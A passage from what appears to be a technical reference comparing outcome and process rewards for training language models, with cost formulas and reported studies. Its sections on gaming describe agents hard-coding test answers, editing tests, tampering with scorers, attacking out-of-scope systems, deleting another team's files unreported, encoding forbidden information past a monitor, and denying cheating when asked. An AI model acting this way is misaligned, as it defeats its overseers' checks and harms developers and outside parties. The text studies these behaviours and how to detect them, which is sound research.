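At equal spending, this study found no detectable difference between the two. The PRM-trained model led the model rewarded for final answers by three questions in 500, which is within the sampling error of about two percentage points on each score. When a separate judge scored the working, the PRM-trained model again had no advantage. It scored 0.761 at best, compared with 0.780 for the model trained with rule-based partial credit.

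The result is more striking because the set-up put the outcome reward at a disadvantage. The model made only two attempts at each problem, and GRPO learns nothing from an outcome reward when both succeed or both fail, which happens at least half the time. However, Wilhelm and Kao used one family of models and few training runs, and the tasks were short, so the study provides little evidence about agents.

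Step rewards look better in studies that count only attempts. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds PRM scores to an outcome reward and finds that eight attempts per problem generally do as well as sixteen with outcomes alone, an r of about 2. If checking answers is free, adding the PRM lowers the total cost only if scoring an attempt costs less than generating one. According to the paper, this comparison doesn't fully count the PRM's computation, and training can cost substantially more.

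### Why the results differ

The length of the task explains some of the disagreement. Three-quarters of GSM8K's test problems have worked solutions of two to four steps, so when an answer is wrong, the error can be in only a few places. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, observes that as tasks grow longer, a single reward at the end provides a sparser and noisier signal for each step. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained on outcomes alone stopped improving after about 200 updates, as its choices became less varied. With step rewards, it kept improving and reached 78.7% on one benchmark.

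Some of this benefit is available without anyone judging the steps. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, a record of which earlier text it drew on, to divide the credit for an outcome among the steps. On simulated science tasks, this improved results at every checkpoint and reduced interactions with the environment by 29.9%.

The strength of the starting model matters too, though the pattern is uneven. On the same school problems, the two rewards gave similar results with a 70-billion-parameter model but differed by ten points with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. A weak model fails more often, and step scores can still rank its failures. DeepSeek's first trials of outcome rewards, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on AIME. Outcome rewards did work on another small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, so size wasn't the only factor. That model reached 22.3% on AIME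 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. The benefit of step scores also doesn't always shrink as models get larger. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training that used Monte Carlo step scores with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 57.2% with step scores and 55.0% with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 68.7% and 66.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The two methods used the same training problems and settings but not the same number of attempts.

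A small model may learn more from imitating a stronger model than from being rewarded for either results or steps. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 updates that rewarded results, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1. This comparison leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which a developer who can already use such a model doesn't have to pay.

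Verifier quality affects the strength of the outcome baseline. In the controlled comparison by Lightman and colleagues, replacing the answer key with a labeller that could detect faulty working improved the outcome-trained model without any step labels. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward, and that using a model to compare answers with a reference works best when the answers are short.

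Finally, the term "process reward" covers step scores of very different quality. Worked solutions helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek found that its PRMs led to reward hacking. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared two sources of step scores by training the same 8-billion-parameter model either with a program that checked its intermediate claims or with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then rated the reasoning on four qualities. The average was 3.42 with the program and 2.25 with the judge, whose rewards had encouraged rambling, self-questioning text instead of accurate claims. Using the judge also made training take about 25% longer, so the program was both better and faster, at least for claims that a program can check.

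## How each reward is gamed, and what that costs

Examples of gaming include a judge that comes to reward rambling and a test suite that a broken program can pass. Both belong to D, the distortion loss in the cost rule. Accidental verifier errors mostly slow training down, but gaming gets worse as training goes on because the algorithm reinforces whichever attempts exploit the flaw.

### How a model learns to pass without doing the task

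Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. The agent can fix the fault, but it can also hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test file so that anything passes. All three earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to choose the honest repair. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on unintended solutions.

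Which strategy wins depends on how often the model already tries each one. In the simplest case, with one adjustable parameter per strategy, the average REINFORCE update to strategy k is proportional to

$$p_k\,(R_k - \bar R)$$

where p_k is the probability of the strategy, R_k is its reward and R̄ is the average reward over all attempts. On a hard task, say that the model fixes the fault in 2% of attempts, cheats in 6% and fails in the rest. The average reward is 0.08, so the push towards cheating is 0.06 × 0.92 = 0.055 and the push towards fixing is 0.018. Cheating gets three times the reinforcement, and its lead grows as it becomes more common. On an easier task, where the model fixes the fault 60% of the time and still cheats in 6% of attempts, fixing gets ten times the reinforcement.

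Finished models show a similar pattern. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models long tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with the scoring function. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training against cheating works only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, a developer who keeps choosing harder tasks to keep a strong model learning also raises the risk of teaching it to cheat.

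### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

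These rates give a rough size for the distortion loss. If people run an agent U times, it cheats in a share h of the runs, and each undetected cheat costs L, then

$$D = U\,h\,L$$

The table assumes 100,000 runs and a cost of $20 per cheat. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the tracker.

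| Model | Runs with cheating | Distortion loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $16,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | $22,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $82,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $160,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $372,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $1,018,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $1,256,000 |

In the earlier worked example, the outcome reward was $550 cheaper than the process reward before counting distortion. If each cheat costs $20, 28 of them would cancel that saving, and even GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat that many times in 3,500 runs. This comparison favors process rewards because it assumes they would have prevented all the cheating.

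These figures don't show how much of the cheating comes from outcome rewards, because they reflect everything a developer did in training, including any training against cheating. Everyday work may also offer fewer opportunities to cheat than test scenarios do. But the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that rewarding results doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate of cheating.

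The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by having agents break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. It counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules prohibit. All five models cheated without being prompted to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Agents looked up published solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task and probed the scoring software for answers. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the agent kept trying until its code contacted internet services outside AISI and set off a security alert.

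Cheating can account for a large part of a measured success rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), working for the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Of the 73.9% they didn't solve honestly, 21% (15.4/73.9) still counted as passes. If a developer used these passes as a reward, the verifier would have a false-positive rate of 21%, and training would raise it.

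Gaming a reward can also harm people who have nothing to do with the training. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. InternetUA also reports an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* studies the same kind of spread with invented tasks, in which the model is told how its reward will be calculated and which commands it can use. If cheating does spread, the formula for D gives too low a value, because it counts only the cheats themselves.

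### When a model in training exploits a PRM

PRMs miss some flaws too. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in several ways, first by editing solutions. Rewording a solution or making it longer hardly changed the scores, as a developer would want. But deleting the question lowered the average score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that PRM can't be checking whether a solution answers the question. Adding an unfounded assumption lowered the average score from another PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, by only 0.15.

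They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model solve new problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounts for (0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246), or 43%, of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from better reasoning.

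With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistakes, so a PRM trained to find mistakes gives it the maximum reward.

AIME is far too hard for a model of this size, so an outcome reward might not have taught it much either. But the experiment shows that PRM scores can rise substantially without any progress on the task. PRMs also seem to be least reliable on the hardest problems, where developers most want help. *VeriGate* found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on 500 MATH problems, but that many correct solutions to a harder set scored low.

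### Adding up step scores, or taking the lowest

A developer who uses a PRM has to combine many step scores into one reward, and the usual method in reinforcement learning is to add them. The table shows four ways to do this for the badge problem, using invented scores. Each sound step gets 0.9, and the wrong addition at the end gets 0.1. True but useless lines such as 64 − 16 = 48 get 0.95, because they contain so little that could be wrong. An opening sentence with no mathematics gets 0.99.

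| Attempt | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, five steps, answer 320 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Wrong addition, five steps, answer 340 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Wrong addition plus ten useless lines | 13.2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Opening sentence only, no answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When step scores are summed, a wrong solution with ten useless lines scores almost three times as high as a sound one, and another ten lines would raise its score further. Averaging removes the reward for length, but useless lines still make a mistake count for less. Padding can't raise the minimum, which is the score of the worst line. But the average, the product and the minimum all give the empty sentence a higher score than a real solution, and the model trained with the Qwen PRM learned to exploit this.

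Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum in training. Under their minimum rule, if step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for leading to it, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training software, which adds rewards up, they first multiply each score by a weight:

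$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\,r_i$$

When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the sum of the new scores is close to that score. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.1, the wrong attempt in the table gets 0.101, and the ten useless lines raise this only to 0.103.

Summing the scores can also teach the model to plan and to avoid solving. In one attempt from their training, the model spent three steps discussing how to approach the problem and six solving it, with several mistakes. Adding up the scores from each step onwards gave the three planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solving steps negative credits. The minimum rule gave all nine steps negative credits, with the largest penalty on the first mistake.

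With the sum, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, it averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 of a version rewarded for correct answers. It matched that version's accuracy on the MATH problems in about 30% as many updates, which suggests an r of about 3.3 before counting the cost of the PRM.

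That gain did not last. At about update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless first line scores well even if nothing follows it. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Their figure of 49.3 comes from the best version saved during training, which a developer can find only by checking answers.

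Models can also exploit the definition of a step. In one version of the algorithm, the baseline subtracted an average step score at every step, which penalised solutions with many steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, so the PRM's score no longer showed where a mistake was.

### Rewarding plans before their results are known

A PRM can miss a bad step, but an agent can also combine steps that look harmless one at a time. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for this problem, which they call multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s_i that maximises

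$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The second term is the reward the agent can expect later, with γ setting how much later rewards count. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get by cheating, training reinforces it. MONA removes that term and maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In a REINFORCE-style update, the algorithm weights the tokens of each step by that step's own reward, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the weight. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer approves in advance.

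Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards for each step.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests from a description of a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that it had never seen. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code. (The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these tasks to show any improvement.)

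In the second, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher than was possible without nationality, even though a monitor that penalised mentions of it found almost none in the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, these agents' performance fell sharply, while that of agents trained with MONA stayed the same. The monitor's penalty had little effect on these results. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the result was much the same.

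The third was a grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent could use one block to obstruct the camera and then push both into the hole. An honest route of 10 moves would earn 0.90 points, while a dishonest one of 25 moves would earn 1.75. Agents learned the dishonest route when training optimized for rewards far enough ahead, but not when trained with MONA. Adding random errors to the overseer's approval made the MONA agent less dependable, but optimizing a few steps further ahead restored its performance without bringing the cheating back.

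In the loan task, MONA lost the accuracy that came from using nationality, which could be as much as 30 percentage points. Nobody wanted that accuracy, or the measured reward that MONA lost in the other two environments. None of the three environments contained a good strategy that an overseer would fail to recognise, so the experiments can't show how much MONA would reduce real performance. The two environments that used language models also had only two steps.

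MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected outputs for each test. And it depends on the approval not being based on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model would decide the loan, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality on to that copy. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

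### What an overseer can't foresee

In 2016, move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo looked like a blunder to the experts watching but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes argues that the same thing would happen in ordinary projects, because overseers lack the agent's context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which its factory tempers steel. This might be an excellent idea, but the overseer hasn't spent months on the design. Because the agent cares only about approval, the overseer must be able to pick the useful email out of thousands that look equally reasonable. Byrnes thinks this could take about as much work as repeating the project.

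Byrnes expects the greatest harm to be to information gathering. If an agent proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the overseer can't tell whether the agent really is unsure. The overseer would then approve purchases that would fill the overseer's own gaps in knowledge, which may differ from the agent's. Byrnes concludes that the loss for very capable systems may be "potentially infinite", meaning that such an AI could do nothing important.

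Prendergast's model of the company in Armenia gives a rough estimate of how much this objection matters. Leaving the choice between two plans to a better-informed manager added about 0.56σ to the average profit, where σ is the spread in profits. Foresight approval loses this gain, because an overseer who can't tell the plans apart would approve either. If σ is $10,000, the loss is about $5,600 per decision. Approval is still the better choice if rewarding profit would lead to cheating that loses more than that.

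One reply is that organisations already make talented people explain their plans to managers who understand less, and accept the lost productivity because the alternative seems worse. Byrnes thinks the comparison fails because even a lazy employee knows there will be a meeting next week and a review in two months, and so cares a little about what happens after an email goes out. An agent trained in this way cares about later consequences only so far as the overseer has already thought of them.

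Farquhar and colleagues reply that approval can rest on more than a quick opinion. A developer could use prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects to judge a proposed action, as long as the judgment doesn't use what happened after the agent acted. These methods would help the overseer foresee more, but they would raise c, the cost of checking a step. The developer must therefore either pay for better foresight or go without some good plans.

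Byrnes reports that Karnofsky defends the method while accepting that an agent trained on approval will learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky considers this much less dangerous than an agent that has learned to pursue unintended outcomes in the world. Byrnes agrees, and also accepts that the method would stop training from reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence. He adds that the method might have no downside for today's systems, or even be a net benefit, and that his pessimism assumes future AI will work differently from language models. The two disagree mainly about very capable systems, and neither has experiments on them. The objection has little force for routine work that a competent overseer can follow.

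### Which gaming an extra check exposes

Someone who looks only at the score will miss both kinds of gaming, so the most useful extra check is usually of whatever the reward doesn't measure. A model that games an outcome reward produces a result that looks right, so the evidence is in its steps, while a model that games a PRM produces steps that score well but no answer.

A fairly cheap check of the steps finds the crudest ways of gaming an outcome reward. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the test answers or edit the tests. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and extra tests that the agents hadn't seen improved detection very little. Agents often describe what they are doing. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the cheating runs contained an explicit rationale, often one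 that presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Asking the agent afterwards is less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in AISI's tests would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

An inspection that catches a share d of the cheats saves hdL per run, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. With L at $20 and d at 80%, it is worth buying at up to 13 cents per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, 66 cents for Claude Fable 5.2 and about $10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An inspection is less valuable if developers also train on its verdicts, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative.

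It can be easier to remove the opportunity to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environments cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points without lowering success on the tasks. This was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Telling models not to cheat helps less. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest warning reduced cheating overall from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models cheated more, and others switched from searching the web to probing the test equipment.

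Gaming of a PRM grows quickly with training, as the collapses at updates 25, 100 and 270 show, but it is also easy to notice. Cheng and colleagues used 512 attempts per update and saved the model every 50 updates. A developer who tested each saved version against an answer key would lose at most about 25,600 attempts, or $2,560 at 10 cents each, and would catch a model that answers "Happy Birthday" before releasing it. A milder fault, such as a tendency toward impressive phrasing, could go unnoticed for much longer. Checking answers during training also helps. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems and used the PRM for the rest, training remained stable and the average score rose from 49.3 to 53.3.

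Outcome cheating can become more harmful without becoming more frequent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. In the formula for D, L would rise while h stayed the same. During training in the loan experiment, the agents first learned a form of cheating that took little coordination between the two steps, and later replaced it with a more profitable one that needed both steps.

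Some gaming gets past both measurements. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the PRM's scores but kept the answer checks. At update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the verifier, and the PRM didn't penalise them because its training data contained nothing similar. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then added a detector for repetition and gave no reward to solutions it flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

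## Combining result rewards with checks on steps

Cheng and colleagues got their best results by checking answers on a tenth of the problems and using a PRM for the rest. There are more deliberate ways to combine the two measurements. Contract theory suggests when a combination should help, although some of its reasoning doesn't apply to training.

### When extra information is worth buying

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the informativeness principle, which states that any additional information about what an agent did, however imperfect, can make both the principal and the agent better off. A signal is useless only if the result already reveals everything the signal does about the agent's work. A developer would therefore need a special reason to ignore step scores if they were free, and the normal reason for leaving them out is that they cost money.

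In Holmstrom's example, a repairer's effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner sees only the running time, the best contract gets half the effort the owner would get by seeing it directly. Their joint welfare, on Holmstrom's measure, is then 9/16 instead of 3/4, so seeing the effort is worth at most 3/16. Edmans (2014) points out in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* that the principle establishes only that more precise information helps, and that the principal still has to work out how much it helps and compare that with the cost.

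Holmstrom assumes that the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, which better describes a model in training. Step scores are therefore worth adding only if they reduce the number of attempts needed or expose bad work that the verifier accepts.

The principle can also fail when the reward has to follow a simple formula. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) note in *Optimal Monitoring Design* that it doesn't apply to linear contracts, which give each measure a fixed weight, and that ignoring an informative signal can be best under such contracts. Developers often use this kind of formula, adding step scores to the outcome reward with fixed weights. In the GSM8K experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, giving the step scores 10% of the weight produced a lower score than using the outcome reward alone.

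### Sharing out credit without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Their method is called potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a number Φ, the potential, for every situation the model can be in, such as an estimate of its chance of success. If r_t is the original reward for step t, the new one is

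$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

where Φ_t is the potential just before step t, and the potential after the last step is zero. (If later rewards count for less, the same discount applies to Φ_{t+1}.) Adding up the new rewards from step t onwards, every potential cancels except one, which leaves R − Φ_t, where R is the outcome reward. Φ_t depends only on what happened before step t, so it lowers the value of every option at that step by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best behaviour, unless the developer knows more about the task.

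The table applies this to the badge problem, with invented estimates of the model's chance of reaching 320.

| Step | Chance of success before it | New reward if the answer is 320 | New reward if step 5 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The totals differ by 1, just as the outcome rewards do. A useless line such as 64 − 16 = 48 doesn't change the chance of success, so it gets no reward, and padding no longer raises the total. If the potential is 0.3 too high after some step, the reward for that step is 0.3 too high and the reward for the next is 0.3 too low.

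Shaping helps only if the algorithm gives each step its own credit. It would have no effect on GRPO with one total reward per attempt, because the potential at the start is the same for every attempt at a prompt and the baseline cancels it. If each step gets credit for all rewards from that step onwards, its credit is R − Φ_t, which amounts to a separate baseline for each step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for algorithms that estimate the value of each action. For these algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, which can speed up learning without changing the goal.

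Ng and colleagues' guarantee concerns the sum of the rewards, so it no longer applies if each step gets only its own new reward. Errors in the potential can then teach the wrong behaviour, even though this method would put all the blame for 340 on step 5. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) gives a condition that covers any process reward. At every point in an attempt, each action that maximises the total process reward from there on must also maximise the expected outcome, so even a tie between a good action and a bad one breaks the condition. A simple way to satisfy it is to keep the errors in these totals below half the gap between the best action and the next best. If the best action leads to success 80% of the time and the next best 70%, errors of less than 5 percentage points are harmless.

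Wu and colleagues tested this on small models that could pay to consult tools before guessing a hidden answer. Models trained on outcomes behaved much like the best planner. Models rewarded only for the immediate progress from each query came closest to a short-sighted rule that picks each query as if it were the last. When actions also got credit for later progress, the conflict between rewarding progress and rewarding outcomes disappeared once each further step counted for about 90 to 95% as much as the one before. Shaped rewards kept the models close to the best planner, even with added disturbances. But Wu and colleagues chose disturbances that left the best actions unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a PRM's mistakes would have.

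Like step scores derived from outcomes, shaping can reduce n but doesn't correct the verifier's mistakes. An attempt that cancels the 6s in 16/64 and reaches 320 still gets the full total. The developer also pays for both measurements, so shaping is cheaper than the outcome reward alone only if

$$Tc < (r-1)(g+m)$$

where r is now the number of attempts that outcomes alone need for each attempt with shaping. With the earlier prices of 10 cents to generate an attempt and 1 cent to check its outcome, an r of 2 justifies paying up to 0.55 cents for each of 20 step checks. At 5 cents a check, r would have to be above 10.

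### Scoring steps only when every attempt fails

With a success rate of 5% and eight attempts per prompt, all the attempts fail 66% of the time and GRPO learns nothing. The method in *VeriGate*, from May 2026, uses a PRM only in these cases:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the verifier checks the answers.
2. If some are right and some are wrong, ordinary GRPO uses the verifier's rewards. If all are right, the PRM isn't needed.
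3. If all are wrong, the PRM scores every step. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average credit across all eight attempts and divides by the standard deviation.

Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH prompts and 82.9% of the prompts in a harder collection. On MATH, the rule therefore avoids more than half of the PRM's work.

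The table shows how this model scored after training with different rewards. Dr.GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects a bias in the original.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, GRPO | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Verifier, Dr.GRPO | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| PRM only, product of step scores | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| PRM only, VeriGate's step credits | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Verifier, then product of step scores if all fail | 39.6 | 26.7 |
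| Verifier, then VeriGate's step credits if all fail | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the verifier's result decide whenever there is one. This raised the average for the product of step scores from 10.0 to 26.7, and the more detailed credits added only 1.1 points. Adding the verifier's reward to every step score at a fixed weight did not consistently improve results.

The paper's reported gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements, which look large when the starting score is low. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from one set of contest problems, and the larger model's improvement on AIME, from 6.67% to 10%, is one more correct answer out of 30. Dr.GRPO achieves more than half of the smaller model's average gain without a PRM. The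 scores also don't account for the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter PRM, so a developer should probably try Dr.GRPO first.

*VeriGate* includes a proof that a writing style can't game the method by raising every step's credit by the same amount, because subtracting the average removes the effect. The proof doesn't cover useless lines, because they raise the credits of earlier steps only in the attempts that contain them. Using the PRM only on prompts where every attempt fails should limit the damage, but PRMs are least reliable on these hard problems.

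Researchers scored the trained models with a different PRM from the one used in training. The VeriGate model got 0.14 and the model trained only on the product of step scores got 0.03, although the training PRM had scored the second model higher. This suggests that the VeriGate model gamed the training PRM less. But both models got under 2% of answers right in this comparison, so the better step scores hadn't yet led to more correct answers.

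Scoring a model's steps only after its result fails the verifier can make training faster, but it can't catch cheating that passes. The approach resembles a 1986 finding by Ronald Dye, which Georgiadis and Szentes describe. Under certain conditions, an employer who sees one free signal of effort should pay for another only if the free one is bad.

### Inspecting a sample of the successes

To catch such cheating, the developer has to inspect attempts that pass. Economists have studied a similar problem since *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which analysed contracts in which only the owner knows how much they have unless someone pays to verify it. A loan keeps verification cheap because the lender needs to examine the borrower's accounts only after a missed payment. In training, the developer needs to check passes instead, because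 they earn the reward.

The following rule for how often to inspect is this reference's own. Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An honest attempt passes with probability q, and a cheating attempt always passes. The developer inspects the steps in a share p of the passing attempts, and each inspection catches cheating with probability d. An attempt caught cheating gets −L instead of 1. (Here L is a penalty, not the cost of an undetected cheat.) The average reward for cheating is

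$$(1-pd) - pdL = 1 - pd(1+L)$$

while the average for honest work is q. REINFORCE favours the strategy with the higher average reward, so cheating has no advantage if

$$pd \ge \frac{1-q}{1+L}$$

The table gives the share of passing attempts to inspect if an inspection catches 60% of cheats.

| Honest success rate | No penalty (L = 0) | L = 1 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 75% | 25% |
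| 40% | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 6% |

Only withholding the reward from a model caught cheating works poorly on hard tasks, because honest attempts at them seldom earn anything. The developer should also inspect hard tasks more often. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) similarly shows that an employer should spend more on assessing the tasks that the worker is most inclined to neglect.

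In the earlier worked example, checking all 20 steps of an attempt cost $1. If an honest model passes 40% of the time and the developer inspects a sixth of the passes, inspection adds 6.7 cents per attempt, or $667 over 10,000 attempts. The outcome reward alone is better if cheating would cost less than the inspection. The outcome reward with inspection costs $1,767 in total, slightly more than the $1,650 for the process reward alone. With L = 1, the developer has to inspect half of the passes and the total rises to $3,100. Rewarding the steps would then be much cheaper, unless the model could game the step scores.

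From these figures, larger penalties seem to cut costs with no downside. *Clause for Concern*, a 2025 paper by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues on contracts with a paid second opinion, describes the same problem with bonuses. A customer who buys computer code can compile it almost for free or pay an expert to inspect it. The customer can always halve the inspection bill, without changing the coder's incentives, by inspecting half as often and paying twice as much for work that passes inspection, so there is no best inspection rate.

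An optimum exists again if inspected work can never earn more than uninspected work. In one example from Garbuz and colleagues with this limit on pay, inspecting 62.5% of the time rather than every time lowers the total cost only from 6.6 to 6.375. But 6 of each total is pay, which has no equivalent in training. The cost of inspection falls by 37.5%, from 0.6 to 0.375.

In training, noise discourages rare inspections with huge penalties. At the minimum inspection rate, the variance of the reward for cheating is

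$$(1-q)^2\,\frac{1-pd}{pd}$$

With q = 0.4, the variance of the reward for cheating is 0.84 when L = 1 and 3.24 when L = 5. The larger penalty cuts inspections by two-thirds, but the algorithm needs more attempts to learn that cheating isn't worthwhile. Under GRPO, a large penalty also distorts the credit for other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose that one of eight attempts gets −5 for cheating, three get 1 for succeeding and four get 0 for failing honestly. The average reward is −0.25, so the honest failures score above average and the update makes them more likely.

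### Missed cheats and false accusations

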